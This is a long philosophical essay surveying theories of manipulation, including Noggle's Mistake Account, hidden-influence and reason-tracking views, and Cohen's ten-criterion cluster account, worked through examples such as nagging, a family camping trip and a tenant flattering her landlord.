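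Sulking violates the standard for emotions. Suppose Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food and she wants Lebanese. Gretel already knows what he wants, so he need not give her any false belief. According to Noggle, Hansel plays on her sympathy so that his preference will weigh more in her decision than it should when it is her turn to choose.

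On this theory, whether an influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which the influencer tries to move the lever. Someone who describes starving children vividly, so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight, does not manipulate the listener, even though the description works on the emotions. A psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own beliefs is also not manipulating the patient but providing therapy. Noggle therefore rejects any definition that lists inherently manipulative techniques, even a complete list, because the same technique can be manipulative in one case and benign in another.

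The theory also has to specify whose idea of the ideal counts, and Noggle chose the influencer's. He wanted manipulation to resemble lying, in which a speaker asserts what he believes is false, even if it happens to be true. He also thought that a rule against manipulation makes little sense unless people can tell when they are breaking it. Influencers know what they consider true, relevant and appropriate, even if they are wrong.

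This choice has awkward consequences. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does not act manipulatively, because he thinks the fear is warranted. Neither does a child who sulks because she truly believes her wishes matter more than other people's. Noggle accepts both results and replies that such people deserve criticism on other grounds. But much everyday sulking is probably sincere in this way, and sulking was one of the cases the theory was supposed to explain.

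Barnhill, in *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, accepts Noggle's general approach but finds it too broad. In one of her fictional cases, Dick Cheney gets President George W. Bush to approve torture and other harsh policies by flattering his image of himself as a tough man. In another, the adviser Karl Rove gets Bush to approve the same policies by telling him they will help him win re-election. Barnhill considers only Cheney's approach manipulative, even though an appeal to self-interest can also make a person fall short of an ideal, by making him too self-interested.

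She responds by adding the condition that the target must fall short in a way that is typically not in the target's self-interest, or is likely not to be in the present context. This separates the two cases, but it looks more like a repair than a consequence of the original idea, because it is not obvious why a theory of leading people astray should make an exception when this benefits them.

### Hidden influence

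In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that the target is not consciously aware of how someone is influencing her and could not easily become aware of it. The political theorist Alan Ware had suggested something similar in 1981. The definition fits influences that people rarely notice, such as a surgeon's choice between quoting a survival rate and a fatality rate. If autonomy requires critical reflection, the definition also explains why manipulation threatens autonomy, since people cannot reflect on an influence they have not noticed.

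Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, objects that people can hardly fail to notice nagging, peer pressure or a guilt trip. In Barnhill's example of a guilt trip, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, but her father wants her to save her money. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels the trip, although she may know what he is doing and how it works.

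A defender could say that only the manipulator's intention must be hidden. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. For Gregory Whitfield, manipulators must use methods that make their intentions obscure and deniable. These versions cover Iago, who poses as Othello's friend, but not a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone, because she makes no secret of wanting it.

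A theorist could deny that such cases are manipulation, but would then have to exclude at least four of Irving's ten tactics: the guilt trip, peer pressure, nagging and the open threat to sulk. It seems more plausible that manipulators often hide their influence because hiding it helps it succeed. People are less likely to resist what they do not notice, so manipulators have a reason to hide what they are doing whether or not manipulation has to be hidden.

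### Careless influence

In Michael Klenk's theory (2022), manipulation depends on the influencer's attitude. A manipulator, he argues, disregards whether the chosen method reveals reasons for the target to think, feel or act as the manipulator wishes. This fits nagging well, because the teenager who wants a phone doesn't care whether her twentieth request gives her parents any reason to buy it. She need not hide anything or intend them to make a bad decision.

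However, people are often careless about reasons in harmless ways. Cohen gives the example of a friendly pat on the shoulder that encourages a colleague at a difficult moment. He uses it against a different theory, but it also seems to be a problem for Klenk's, since few people who comfort a colleague stop to ask whether the gesture reveals a reason to feel better. Klenk could answer that the pat does reveal a relevant fact, that the colleague has support. But the person who gives it may not have thought about that, and Klenk's theory concerns what the influencer cares about.

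Cohen also describes an influencer who is very careful about reasons. Michael has excellent career advice for Rachel, and he intends to follow it himself. He knows that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he explains the plan in an unenthusiastic voice to keep her from suspecting that he will follow it too. He wants her to accept the advice because it is good. Cohen thinks that Michael still acts manipulatively, which would mean that not all manipulation is careless. But this judgment is less secure than the one about nagging, and many people would probably call Michael tactful.

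### Influence that fails to track reasons

According to Cohen, the most popular account is that manipulation either bypasses or subverts rational decision-making. He objects that the "bypass" part covers far too much. A customer who smiles at a clerk, or an applicant who dresses smartly for an interview, hopes to make an impression without offering an argument, but people do not normally call this manipulation.

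Moti Gorin showed that the "bypass or subvert" account also leaves out some cases of manipulation. In his example, Jacques believes in God and is convinced that without God, life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments against the existence of God and presents them to him. Jacques reflects on them, accepts them and kills himself. His reasoning works as it should throughout. If James manipulates him, then a manipulator can use good arguments and leave his victim's rational capacities intact.

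Gorin's own view is that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. On the definition that Cohen quotes, the manipulator influences someone deliberately and without coercion, and at least one of the following is true:

- He believes that the target lacks sufficient reason to do what he wants.
- He believes that the target has sufficient reason, but this is not what motivates him.
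- The target's sufficient reason does motivate him, but he deliberately gets the target to act for some other reason.
- He uses means that do not reliably track reasons.

James's interest in the inheritance brings him under the second condition. But the definition has four alternative conditions, and "failing to track reasons" unites them only if it means the same thing in each. In the first two, the failure lies in the influencer's beliefs or motives. In the third, the influencer's own reason differs from the one he leads the target to act on, and in the fourth, the failure lies in the method.

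Two cases from Cohen suggest that applying the conditions also requires prior judgment. In both, David truthfully tells Dina that a party will be full of useful contacts, hoping that she will bring a friend he wants to date. In the first, Dina asks him whether she should go, and Cohen thinks that David's motive is irrelevant and he is simply giving good advice. In the second, David approaches Dina, knowing that she is attracted to him and will read more into the suggestion. Cohen considers this manipulative. Gorin's definition does not mention who starts the conversation or what the invitation means to Dina, so anyone applying it must already have a sense of which motives matter.

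Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that manipulation requires more than a failure to track reasons. On his view, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action. The victim then either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Manipulators do this by using her capacity to reason and act rather than bypassing it. The theory explains what is wrong with Iago's influence better than the "bypass" view does, since Othello thinks hard about Desdemona and goes wrong because of it. Jacques is a more difficult case for the theory because, if the arguments are good and he follows them correctly, it is unclear which of his efforts James interferes with.

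The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of what kind of reasons count in these theories. Suppose an heir plans to keep money that his late aunt promised to his sister, and his sister makes him feel guilty until he hands it over. She has helped him respond to his reasons if moral reasons count, but hindered him from doing so if only his own interests count.

If we try to avoid the choice by counting every reason that bears on the decision, the heir has reasons on both sides. We must then know which are stronger before we can say whether his sister led him towards or away from what he had most reason to do. Noggle's early theory avoids part of this difficulty by using the influencer's standards, but then the answer depends on what the sister happens to think about promises.

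### Coercion, deception and a vice

Patricia Greenspan's 2003 proposal lies between a fully unified account and a plain disjunction. She suggested that manipulation partly belongs to both coercion and deception without fitting squarely into either. Irving would be a good example if he exerted peer pressure on Tonya and also exaggerated how much her friends would mind. But requiring both elements in every case would exclude manipulation by trickery alone or pressure alone. Greenspan wrote only that cases "seem" to have this mixed character, so her remark is perhaps better read as a description of many real manipulators than as a definition.

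Also in 2003, Marcia Baron described manipulativeness as a vice, following Aristotle's view that a virtue lies between an excess and a deficiency. In her scheme, a person with the deficiency holds back when he ought to intervene, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home. A manipulative person errs toward excess, trying too hard, or in the wrong way, to influence what others do. Trickery and pressure would then both be expressions of the same fault of character.

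However, the same fault can take forms other than manipulation. Coercion is also an excess of influence. So is continuing to offer sound arguments to someone who has every right to decide for herself and has asked the speaker to stop, though this seems tiresome rather than manipulative. Baron's proposal therefore needs a further feature to distinguish manipulation from other kinds of interference. It also describes manipulative people better than manipulative acts, since someone who normally leaves others alone might still guilt-trip a friend once.

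### The Mistake Account

By 2020 Noggle thought that the use of one word for both trickery and pressure "cries out for explanation". His explanation is that both work by getting the target to make a mistake. He set it out in a paper that year, developed it in a book in 2025, and returned to it in an article for a debate with Cohen. In *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), he describes the theory as having four main elements.

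Noggle's account of trickery continues his earlier theory. In trickery, the mistake is the faulty mental state that the trickster induces. His account of pressure is new. Noggle thinks pressure can be manipulative only if it works through akrasia, that is, if the target acts against her own judgment of what is best.

His argument, as Cohen reconstructs it, works by elimination. Suppose Irving wants Tonya to do X and she prefers Y. He could make X so rewarding that it becomes her best option, as an employer does with a good salary. Or he could make Y so costly that X becomes the least bad option, as a robber does with a gun. In both cases Tonya acts rationally if she switches to X. If the reward or penalty is too small to make X her best option, she will switch only if it moves her more than its real size warrants.

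Suppose Y is worth 10 to Tonya and X is worth 4. Irving nags her to choose X. Sticking to Y means enduring the nagging, which lowers its value to her by 3. Y is then worth 7, still more than X, so giving in is a mistake. She might do it anyway because the prospect of immediate quiet tempts her as strongly as a gain of 7 would, although she knows it is worth only 3. The pull of X is then 4 + 7 = 11, against 10 for Y, so she gives in and may regret it within the hour.

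If the nagging lowers the value of Y by 8, Y is worth only 2 to her and X is the better choice. More generally, if refusing lowers the value of Y by c, giving in is a mistake when 10 − c is greater than 4, which means when c is less than 6.

| Cost of refusing | Value of Y after the cost | Value of X | If Tonya chooses X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 | She makes a mistake |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | She chooses one of two equally good options |
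| 8 | 2 | 4 | She chooses rationally |

On the Mistake Account, only the case in the first row can count as manipulative pressure. It may seem strange that Irving stops manipulating Tonya when he nags her harder. Noggle can reply that severe pressure is a different wrong, since a penalty that leaves someone no better option than complying begins to resemble coercion.

But the boundary depends on the gap between the options, not on how severe the pressure is. Suppose another friend, Omar, values Y at 5 and X at 4. If Irving's sulk would lower Y's value to him by 2, Y is worth only 3 and Omar does better to give in. Nobody would call a mild sulk coercion. Yet the same sulk, lowering Y's value by the same amount, would be manipulative pressure if it succeeded with Tonya, who cares much more about Y. Noggle could say that Omar simply decides the matter isn't worth a quarrel. That describes Omar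 reasonably well, but it is less clear that it changes what Irving is doing.

Noggle's early theory has a further problem because it requires the influencer to intend to lead someone astray. The teenager who wants a phone has probably never considered whether her parents will give in from weakness or because peace is worth the price of a phone. If so, the theory implies that she does not manipulate them. The theory handles her case better if it requires only that her nagging work by means of a mistake. Klenk's theory handles it better still, because it describes her indifference to how the nagging works.

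Cohen adds that the size of an incentive cannot be all that matters. He imagines two incentives of equal strength, one financial and one sexual. In some situations the offer of money would not seem manipulative but the offer of sex would, and between some partners the reverse might be true. If the person responds to both in the same disproportionate way, an account based on disproportion must classify both offers alike.

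### Camping and the hesitant friend

In Cohen's main counterexample to the account of pressure, your partner wants to go camping and you don't. While you are discussing it, your partner calls out to ask the children who wants to go camping. They cheer, and you agree to go. You understand exactly what has happened, so there was no trick, and nobody coerced you. You haven't made a mistake either, because you were right to think that going is better than disappointing the children.

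In the notes, Cohen traces the case to a 2014 chapter by Anne Barnhill. In her earlier workshop draft, Barnhill writes only that you agree to go "rather than disappoint your children". Noggle could suggest that, in that version, your children's disappointment moved you more than it should have. The chapter, as Cohen quotes it, rules this out by adding that you "correctly judge" going to be the better choice. In the earlier numbers, staying at home is worth 10 to you, camping is worth 4, and the children's disappointment lowers the value of staying by 8.

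Barnhill had already seen that the case did not fit. In her draft, she distinguishes manipulation of a person, which produces a less than ideal response, from manipulation of a situation, which changes the circumstances so that the ideal response is the one the manipulator wants. She considered Noggle's theory almost right, but she puts the camping trip in the second group and admits that she has no unified account of both. She tells readers not to think about the case again.

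In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, special issue editors De Marco and Davies announced an exchange for September 2026 in which Noggle and Cohen respond to each other's views. Comments by four other philosophers are to follow in March 2027. Whatever Noggle argues there, he has several possible answers to the camping case.

He could set it aside as "maneuvering", the way *Manipulative Actions* treats Rudinow's cases. This answer is harder to give now because, as Cohen points out, Noggle has since treated some changes to people's surroundings as manipulative, such as a cafeteria putting healthy food at eye level so that more customers will take it. Irving's threat to sulk also changes Tonya's circumstances. If the theory excludes every change in circumstances, it excludes much of the pressure that the Mistake Account was meant to explain.

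Noggle could also argue that you do make a mistake, because giving in teaches your partner to do the same next year. In many families this would be true. But if this is the last summer before the children leave home, there may be no next year to worry about, and your partner's move seems no less manipulative.

His best answer is probably that your partner wrongs you in some other way. The two of you were supposed to decide together, and your partner ended the discussion by making it hard to refuse. You can complain about this without calling it manipulation, just as you could complain if your partner had booked the campsite without asking. The reply is coherent and explains the resentment the example provokes. But Barnhill and Cohen both find it natural to call the partner manipulative, and a theorist could use the same reply to dismiss any case that did not fit his theory.

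Cohen gives another case like the camping trip. A beggar follows a family until they enter a shop that sells expensive chocolates, then asks the father for help. The father would not have stopped in the street a minute earlier, but he often gives to charity and wants to set his children an example, so he gives, in accordance with his own values. Like the partner, the beggar has chosen a moment when the response he wants is also a sensible one. If these are cases of manipulation, more are easy to construct.

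Cohen's other case against the account of pressure is weaker. A friend of yours is wavering between two options. You know him well enough to see that he will eventually choose the first, since it is plainly better by his own standards. But he finds final decisions difficult, and the chance may disappear. You rush and prod him until, anxious and irritated, he shouts that he will take it. Cohen regards this as manipulation by pressure and argues that your friend neither makes a mistake nor acts akratically.

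Noggle can answer that this was what *Manipulative Actions* calls "non-rational counselling", not manipulation, because you moved your friend towards the choice you both had reason to think best. He allows that someone who does this may be pushy or cruel, or may fail to respect the other person's right to reject the advice, without being manipulative. What you did does seem pushy. Noggle could also say that the anxiety you caused was excessive, which would make it a faulty emotion and the case one of trickery. But that depends on the details, because a person about to lose a good opportunity has some reason to be anxious.

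Many people could agree that the hesitant friend was merely pushed, so Noggle could give up that case with little harm to his theory. The camping trip is a more serious problem because your partner overrides your wishes for the partner's own ends, as a nagging spouse might, and the only relevant difference is that giving in has become reasonable.

### One feature or a broad label?

Even if Noggle gives up these cases, "mistake" might be only a convenient label for unrelated things. A critic could say that he has replaced the disjunction "trickery or pressure" with another, "faulty mental state or akratic choice", and called it "mistake".

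The criticism is not entirely fair. An empty label would fit whatever cases a theorist wanted, whereas the Mistake Account has definite and sometimes unwelcome implications. It also helps us assess new tactics. Suppose a company makes its subscription difficult to cancel. A customer who knows that the money she would save is worth an hour of forms, but gives up after ten minutes, has made the same kind of mistake as Tonya. A customer who would save very little may be right to give up. Someone may think the company manipulates both customers, but the theory at least gives us something to look for, which a bare list of tactics does not.

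It is still unclear what makes all these failures mistakes, since each fails by a different standard. A false belief fails by the standard of truth, an unfitting fear does not match the situation, and an akratic choice goes against the person's own judgment, even if that judgment is bad. If a man resolves never to speak to his sister again but gives in when she phones in tears, he acts akratically, yet he may well be doing the right thing.

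One can answer that these mistakes are alike at a higher level, since in each case something fails by the standard that applies to it. Similarly, the heart and kidneys do different jobs, but the failure of either matters because the same body depends on both. For the mistakes that manipulators induce, the counterpart of the body might be a person's ability to respond to reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Noggle's 2025 book allows the account to be put in those terms. This would be a real common feature, but the Mistake Account would then face the same question as Gorin and Renzo about which reasons count. The answer matters in the case of the man on the telephone, whose sister led him astray if only his own judgment counts, but perhaps not if moral reasons count.

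Noggle's changing explanation of sulking is another reason for caution. In 1996 he held that the sulker's victim makes a mistake because sympathy leads her to pay too much attention to the sulker's preference. On the later theory, someone who gives in to such pressure makes a mistake by acting akratically to avoid something unpleasant. Both explanations are plausible, and different victims may make different mistakes. But a theorist who can choose among several kinds of mistake will nearly always find one, unless the example expressly rules them all out, as the camping case does.

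Inducing a mistake isn't sufficient for manipulation either. People who dress well for an interview hope to create a more favourable impression than one day's clothes can justify, and Noggle himself doubts that this is manipulation. Cohen concludes that ordinary norms, not ideals, must determine how much distortion is acceptable. If so, identifying manipulation requires knowing the customs of interviews, courtship and friendship as well as what a mistake is. A defender of the theory could accept this and still hold that every case of manipulation involves a mistake, but the theory alone would no longer be enough to identify manipulation.

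"Mistake" therefore unites many cases. It connects Iago's lies with the nagging that people give in to against their better judgment, and it explains why the victims of both might afterwards wish they had decided differently. It does not cover pressure that makes giving in sensible. Anyone who is confident that the camping partner is manipulative has a good reason to reject the Mistake Account as a complete theory, but still has to explain why calling out to the children is manipulation when offering to do all the packing would not be, since both make camping the better choice for you.

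## Manipulation as a cluster of ten criteria, 2025

Cohen's objections to Gorin and Noggle are part of a larger argument against defining manipulation at all. *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (Cohen 2025) instead offers a cluster account, with ten criteria and a metaphor meant to unify them. Both Gorin and Noggle have praised the book. Gorin, in an endorsement printed by the publisher, not a review, describes it as a novel approach to something that "evades the traditional philosophical method of conceptual analysis". Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it by far the most sophisticated defence of the claim that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions, though he also has doubts about how much Cohen counts as manipulation.

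### Recognizing manipulation before defining it

Cohen objects that people can apply these definitions correctly only if they can already recognise manipulation. For example, nobody can work out from Gorin's four conditions alone which of them to use when David recommends a party to Dina. Cohen doesn't try to refute each definition outright. Words for social behaviour are usually vague at the edges, and he thinks it may be unreasonable to reject a definition because it gives the wrong result in a few cases.

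Cohen argues against Noggle by distinguishing the process of an influence from its outcome. Theories on which manipulation bypasses or subverts reason focus on the process, while Noggle focuses on the outcome and asks whether the target ends up with a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Noggle's test is often the right one. Someone who highlights the main points of a text influences readers by how he presents it, but nobody would call him a manipulator, because the highlighting helps them understand the text. Cohen's examples suggest that neither test settles every case.

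- A teacher gives beginners an inaccurate account of a hard topic and later contradicts it, because they will understand the subject better in the end. Cohen takes this example from the medieval philosopher Maimonides and does not regard it as manipulation.
- A Freudian analyst lets a patient transfer to him the love she once felt for a parent, because this helps to uncover what she is hiding. The treatment may do her good, but Cohen considers it a covert seduction and plainly manipulative.
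- A man presents a valid proof to a listener who, he expects, will fail to follow it and be too proud to admit this. The reasoning has no flaw, yet he manipulates the listener into confusion.
- Two people on a bad date fill the time with abstract talk. Neither takes much care over the arguments, and each goes home with a few badly founded beliefs. Neither has manipulated the other.

The teacher and the analyst both use an indirect method and leave the other person better off, but only one of them manipulates. A rule based only on whether the process was straightforward and whether the outcome was good cannot distinguish them, whether it joins the two criteria with "and" or with "or". Cohen concludes that people switch between the tests as the case requires, and that they can do this only because they have a practical understanding of manipulation that comes before any definition.

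Cohen's examples show that existing definitions omit something competent speakers know, but they may not show that nobody could put it into words. A radiologist needs years of practice to recognize pneumonia on an X-ray, yet one can define pneumonia without mentioning that skill. In his examples, the pupils would probably not mind learning how their teacher had proceeded, whereas the patient might feel used. A theorist could build that difference into a definition without presupposing the concept of manipulation. The new definition might face counterexamples of its own, but Cohen would have to find them.

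### The ten criteria

In the chapter *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, Cohen names ten criteria that contribute to making an influence manipulative. The illustrative examples in the table are not his.

| Criterion | Example |
|---|---|
| Kind of intention | A salesman uses phrases that he has found make customers reach for their wallets |
| Intensity of intention | A suitor spends a week planning every remark he will make at dinner |
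| Getting into the target's head | A woman knows that her brother can't bear to be called lazy, and chooses that word |
| Exploiting psychological vulnerability | A caller asks a recent widower for money because he is lonely |
| Bypassing or subverting rational control | A shop invents a high "original price" so that the real one seems low |
| Nontransparency | An employee leaves job advertisements where a rival will find them |
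| Effect on the target | After a friend's hints, a student drops a course she loved |
| Acting for the influencer's sake | An agent recommends the house that pays him the larger commission |
| Making the target a pawn in a larger plan | A courtier befriends the king's barber so that rumours will reach the king |
| Low expectation of such influence | A doctor flirts with a patient to get him to take his pills |

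None of the criteria is necessary. The more of them an influence meets, the closer it comes to a prototype, or standard example, of manipulation. Many of the criteria also vary in degree, so there is no sharp boundary between clear cases of manipulation and clear cases of something else.

Deception and pressure, the two halves of the usual disjunctive definition, do not appear on the list by name. Deception is usually nontransparent, so the list covers much of it indirectly. It covers pressure less well. A teenager who nags for a phone is persistent, acts for her own sake and may wear down her parents' judgment. But she hides nothing, needs little insight into their minds and behaves as parents expect teenagers to. Nagging is therefore further from Cohen's prototype than flattery is. This may accurately describe how people use the word "manipulation". But someone who started from cases like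 Faden and Beauchamp's intimidating doctor might suspect that Cohen chose the criteria with trickery in mind.

Two of the ten criteria concern intention, which raises a question about people who manipulate without noticing it. In a Thoughtfox review that the publisher also quotes, Christopher Giofreda wonders how often decisions are themselves unconscious. A mother might sigh whenever her son mentions moving out, but never have asked herself why. On a theory that requires a manipulative intention, either she is not manipulating him or she has a hidden intention to do so. Cohen can leave her intentions open and look at the other eight criteria.

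Cohen also omits unethicalness, which was on Ackerman's list, because he wants a purely descriptive concept. He follows the philosopher Allen Wood, who argued that words like "manipulation" are more useful in moral argument if they refer to facts that could give us reasons to condemn an act. "Exploiting" and "pawn" are not neutral words, but Cohen could restate them as using a weakness and giving someone a part in a plan.

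### Seeing a person operated like a machine

A list of criteria does not explain how they combine. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen (2025) argues that perception combines them. He first observes that argument is hard to separate from other kinds of influence. "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a sneer, depending on the speaker's tone, and tone is not an argument. Even excellent reasons have to be offered in some tone and at some moment, so if every influence of this kind were manipulation, all speech would be manipulative.

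Most such mixtures of argument and other influence are unremarkable. But if a colleague's compliments gradually become more frequent and better timed, at some point an observer begins to see them as manipulation. Cohen thinks no formula can locate this point, because too many features interact in too many ways. In another of his examples, someone tells a partner, "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" This could be an honest reminder of the consequences of a choice, manipulative pressure or an outright threat, depending on factors such as how serious the speaker seems and how vulnerable the listener is.

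According to Cohen, the observer sees mechanification, an influence on a person that looks like the operation of a machine. He calls this a conceptual metaphor, one that people think with and don't just use as decoration. English speakers think of time as money, for instance, when they talk of spending, saving or wasting it. In the same way, they say that manipulators push people's buttons or pull their strings. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* also compared the mind to a machine, with three levers, but he could have stated his definition without the comparison, whereas Cohen considers the metaphor part of the concept.

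Cohen denies that every deception is manipulative, first in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (2023) and again in the first chapter of the book. One of his examples is Smith, who has woken up in a foul mood. A passer-by asks whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows, but he says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. He deceives the passer-by to get rid of him, but he does not operate him, since he gives no thought to how the man's mind works and has no use for him in any plan. Rudinow reached a similar verdict about the man at the fork, but his reason was that the travellers' goals stayed the same.

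### A tenant and her landlord

Cohen opens the book with an ordinary morning of small manipulations, ending with a big smile for a grouchy landlord on the stairs. A longer story about a landlord can show how the criteria work together.

Suppose a tenant wants to pay 1,000 euros a month instead of 1,200. Her landlord lives alone, and she learns that he restored the staircase himself and that hardly anyone has noticed. She admires it, and for six weeks she praises it whenever they meet, choosing the details that will please him most. Then she asks for a lower rent, and he agrees. Her sincerity doesn't rule out manipulation. Cohen holds that a flatterer can manipulate someone even with true compliments, if she piles them up to get as much as possible out of a person who is susceptible to them.

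The "open game" version changes two criteria. The tenant laughingly announces at the start that she will flatter the landlord until he lowers the rent. He tells her to try, since tenants in the building do this every spring. Her influence is now transparent, and he expects it.

In the "neighbour" version, she keeps her plan to herself as in the original story, but she asks for a lower rent for a neighbour who is about to lose his flat. The landlord can easily spare the money and is glad afterwards that he agreed. The influence no longer has an unwanted effect on him, and she is not acting for her own sake.

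In the table, an act gets 2 points for each criterion it clearly meets, 1 for each it partly meets and 0 for each it does not meet. The scores are illustrative. Cohen does not score cases, and others might score this one differently.

| Criterion | Original | Open game | Neighbour | Reason for the original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of intention | 2 | 2 | 2 | She praises him to make him pliable |
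| Intensity of intention | 2 | 2 | 2 | She keeps it up for six weeks |
| Getting into his head | 2 | 2 | 2 | She has found out what he is proud of |
| Exploiting vulnerability | 2 | 2 | 2 | He is lonely and starved of praise |
| Bypassing or subverting control | 1 | 1 | 1 | He thinks about the request, but warmly disposed towards her |
| Nontransparency | 2 | 0 | 2 | He doesn't know why she is praising him |
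| Effect on the target | 1 | 1 | 0 | He loses 200 euros a month but enjoys the attention |
| Influencer's sake | 2 | 2 | 0 | She wants a lower rent |
| Pawn in a larger plan | 1 | 1 | 1 | He has a part in her plan, but the plan is small |
| Low expectation | 1 | 0 | 1 | Tenants are often friendly, but seldom for six weeks with a purpose |
| Total | 16 | 13 | 13 | |

Most people would probably call the original story manipulation. The open game looks more like haggling. In the neighbour version, many people would forgive the tenant more readily but still say she manipulated the landlord. Cohen might classify the open game as manipulation too, because he thinks manipulation can be a form of play. Even so, it seems a less clear case than the neighbour version.

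### More than a count

Both altered stories have a total of 13. In each, the tenant meets eight of the ten criteria at least partly and five clearly. A rule of the form "at least k of n" therefore classifies both stories the same way, whatever the threshold. If people see manipulation in only one of them, they are not judging by the number of criteria met alone.

Nagging is open and expected, like the open game, but people still call it manipulation. Giving more weight to nontransparency and low expectation, the criteria missing from the game, would therefore not distinguish the two cases. Openness turns flattery into a game because the landlord can enjoy it and play along, but it doesn't turn nagging into a game for parents who are hearing the same request for the twentieth time. How much one criterion matters thus depends on which others are present, which is probably what Cohen means when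 he writes of parameters that interact.

A complicated enough fixed rule can allow for such interactions, but like any fixed rule it would amount to a long disjunction of score profiles, drawn from the 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible ones. If acts with the same profile sometimes deserve different verdicts, the ten criteria must leave out something that matters.

Cohen could reply in three ways, each of which would make his theory different from a k-of-n rule. He could accept that his list is incomplete, or say that it is unsettled whether some profiles count as manipulation. He could also grant that a rule exists in principle but deny that it has anything to do with how people recognize manipulation. Similarly, a face looks friendly because of how its features are arranged, but nobody recognizes a friendly face by checking measurements against a table.

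Counting criteria does have one role in the theory, since an influence comes closer to the prototype as it meets more of them. So an act that isn't manipulation could be closer to the prototype than an act that is. Other categories also allow this. A whale looks more like a typical fish than a seahorse does, but only the seahorse is a fish. Biologists can explain why the whale isn't a fish by pointing to its lungs and ancestry. Cohen has to appeal to how an act looks to explain why it isn't manipulation despite meeting more criteria.

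### An essence after all?

The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Cohen as calling the machine metaphor "constitutive of the concept of manipulation". *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (Cohen 2025) goes further and describes the essence of manipulation as treating others as if they were machines. A cluster concept is supposed to lack an essence. If people can aptly see all manipulative influence, and no other influence, as the operation of a machine, then Cohen has a one-feature definition.

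A defender could reply that the theory has two levels. People see all cases of manipulation in the same way, but the features that make them do so vary from case to case. Humour may be similar, since a pun and a pratfall may have nothing in common except that people find them funny, and for different reasons. On this reading, Cohen is a pluralist about what manipulators do but not about how observers see it. His view then resembles the definition of "poison" as a substance with a certain effect, except that the effect is on the observer instead of the victim.

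This works as a definition only if the metaphor fits manipulation alone. Suppose a drill sergeant shouts an order and forty recruits turn left at once. They look very much like a machine being operated, but the sergeant isn't manipulating anyone. Cohen could reply that everyone on a parade ground expects orders, so the last criterion isn't met, but then it is the criterion that excludes the sergeant, not the metaphor. He could also deny that observers see the recruits as machines, but people say that soldiers drill "like clockwork" because they do see them that way.

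If the sergeant is a counterexample, mechanification may still be common to all manipulation, but it is not unique to manipulation. The theory would then identify a common feature but could not define manipulation by that feature alone, a possibility Wittgenstein allowed for. Cohen would also have reason to avoid the word "essence".

The metaphor also appears in one of the criteria, which the Stanford Encyclopedia gives as the intention "to influence in a mechanifying way". Observers are supposed to see mechanification because an act meets the criteria, but they need the idea of mechanification to apply this one. Cohen could avoid this circularity by redescribing the intention, perhaps as the aim to trigger a response without caring whether the person is convinced. That would bring the criterion close to Klenk's theory of careless influence.

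### When observers disagree

Cohen holds that perception constitutes the concept of manipulation, which raises the question of whose perception counts. It cannot be the target's, because manipulation that the target fails to notice would then not count as manipulation. Othello, for example, sees Iago as an honest friend. Targets can also see manipulation where there is none, as a suspicious man might in every compliment he receives. The influencer's view is no better, because people who manipulate others by sulking often believe that they are merely hurt.

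The obvious solution is to rely on observers who know the facts and are good judges of people. The audience of *Othello*, for example, knows Iago's plans and sees at once what he is doing. Colour is a possible model, since one can say that a thing is red if it looks red in daylight to people with normal sight. Cohen seems to have competent observers in mind too, since he remarks that people need a certain psychological aptitude to apply a definition of manipulation.

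But no test identifies good judges of manipulation the way standard tests identify colour blindness. Requiring judges to recognize the clear cases would not be enough, because two people who agree about Iago may still disagree about the tenant. A salesman who flatters people for a living may see ordinary friendliness where a shy customer sees someone manipulating a lonely man.

Cohen expects such disagreement. He thinks people should agree on paradigm cases but writes that they often disagree about others, and he intends his theory to explain why some of this disagreement is legitimate. This is an advantage in an account of a vague word like "manipulation", because a theory that gave one correct answer about every tenant would probably not match how people use the word.

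Cohen's theory is less satisfactory when something depends on whether an act was manipulation. Suppose the landlord's daughter accuses the tenant of manipulating her father, and the tenant denies it. The criteria at least give them something to discuss. If the tenant didn't know that her father was lonely, the daughter might withdraw the accusation. But if they agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it was manipulation, Cohen's theory may imply that neither is mistaken. The daughter would then have to argue that the tenant did something wrong, whether or not it was manipulation.

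### Harmless manipulation

Cohen's ordinary morning also includes an alarm clock set ten minutes fast and a parent who tells a small girl that dressing quickly will prove she is grown up. Few people would object to either. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Cohen counts many innocuous influences as manipulation, such as using non-rational means to calm someone's insecurities so that people can get along. He concludes that manipulation is "not even typically bad" and seems bad only because the most extreme examples are.

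Cohen's own examples show how hard it is to decide how much to count as manipulation. He lists choosing clothes to impress potential collaborators among the morning's manipulations, yet he used dressing well for a job interview as a counterexample to the "bypass" theory. He used a smile for a clerk as another counterexample but counts the smile for the landlord as manipulation, though both aim at better treatment. His explanation is that such acts can be manipulative under certain descriptions. The cases may differ in relevant ways, since the smile for the landlord takes some effort. But if a storyteller can turn a smile into manipulation by dwelling on the calculation behind it, the theory leaves unclear how much of everyday life is manipulative.

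In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* (2026), Cohen defends the moral claim in two steps. Cohen first denies that manipulation is "pro tanto" wrong, meaning always wrong to some extent, even if other considerations outweigh the wrong. Cohen argues that no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case.

This does not yet establish his conclusion, because every case of manipulation could have some wrong-making feature even if no single feature occurs in all of them. Cohen therefore needs cases with no wrong-making feature at all, and he might find them in the second step.

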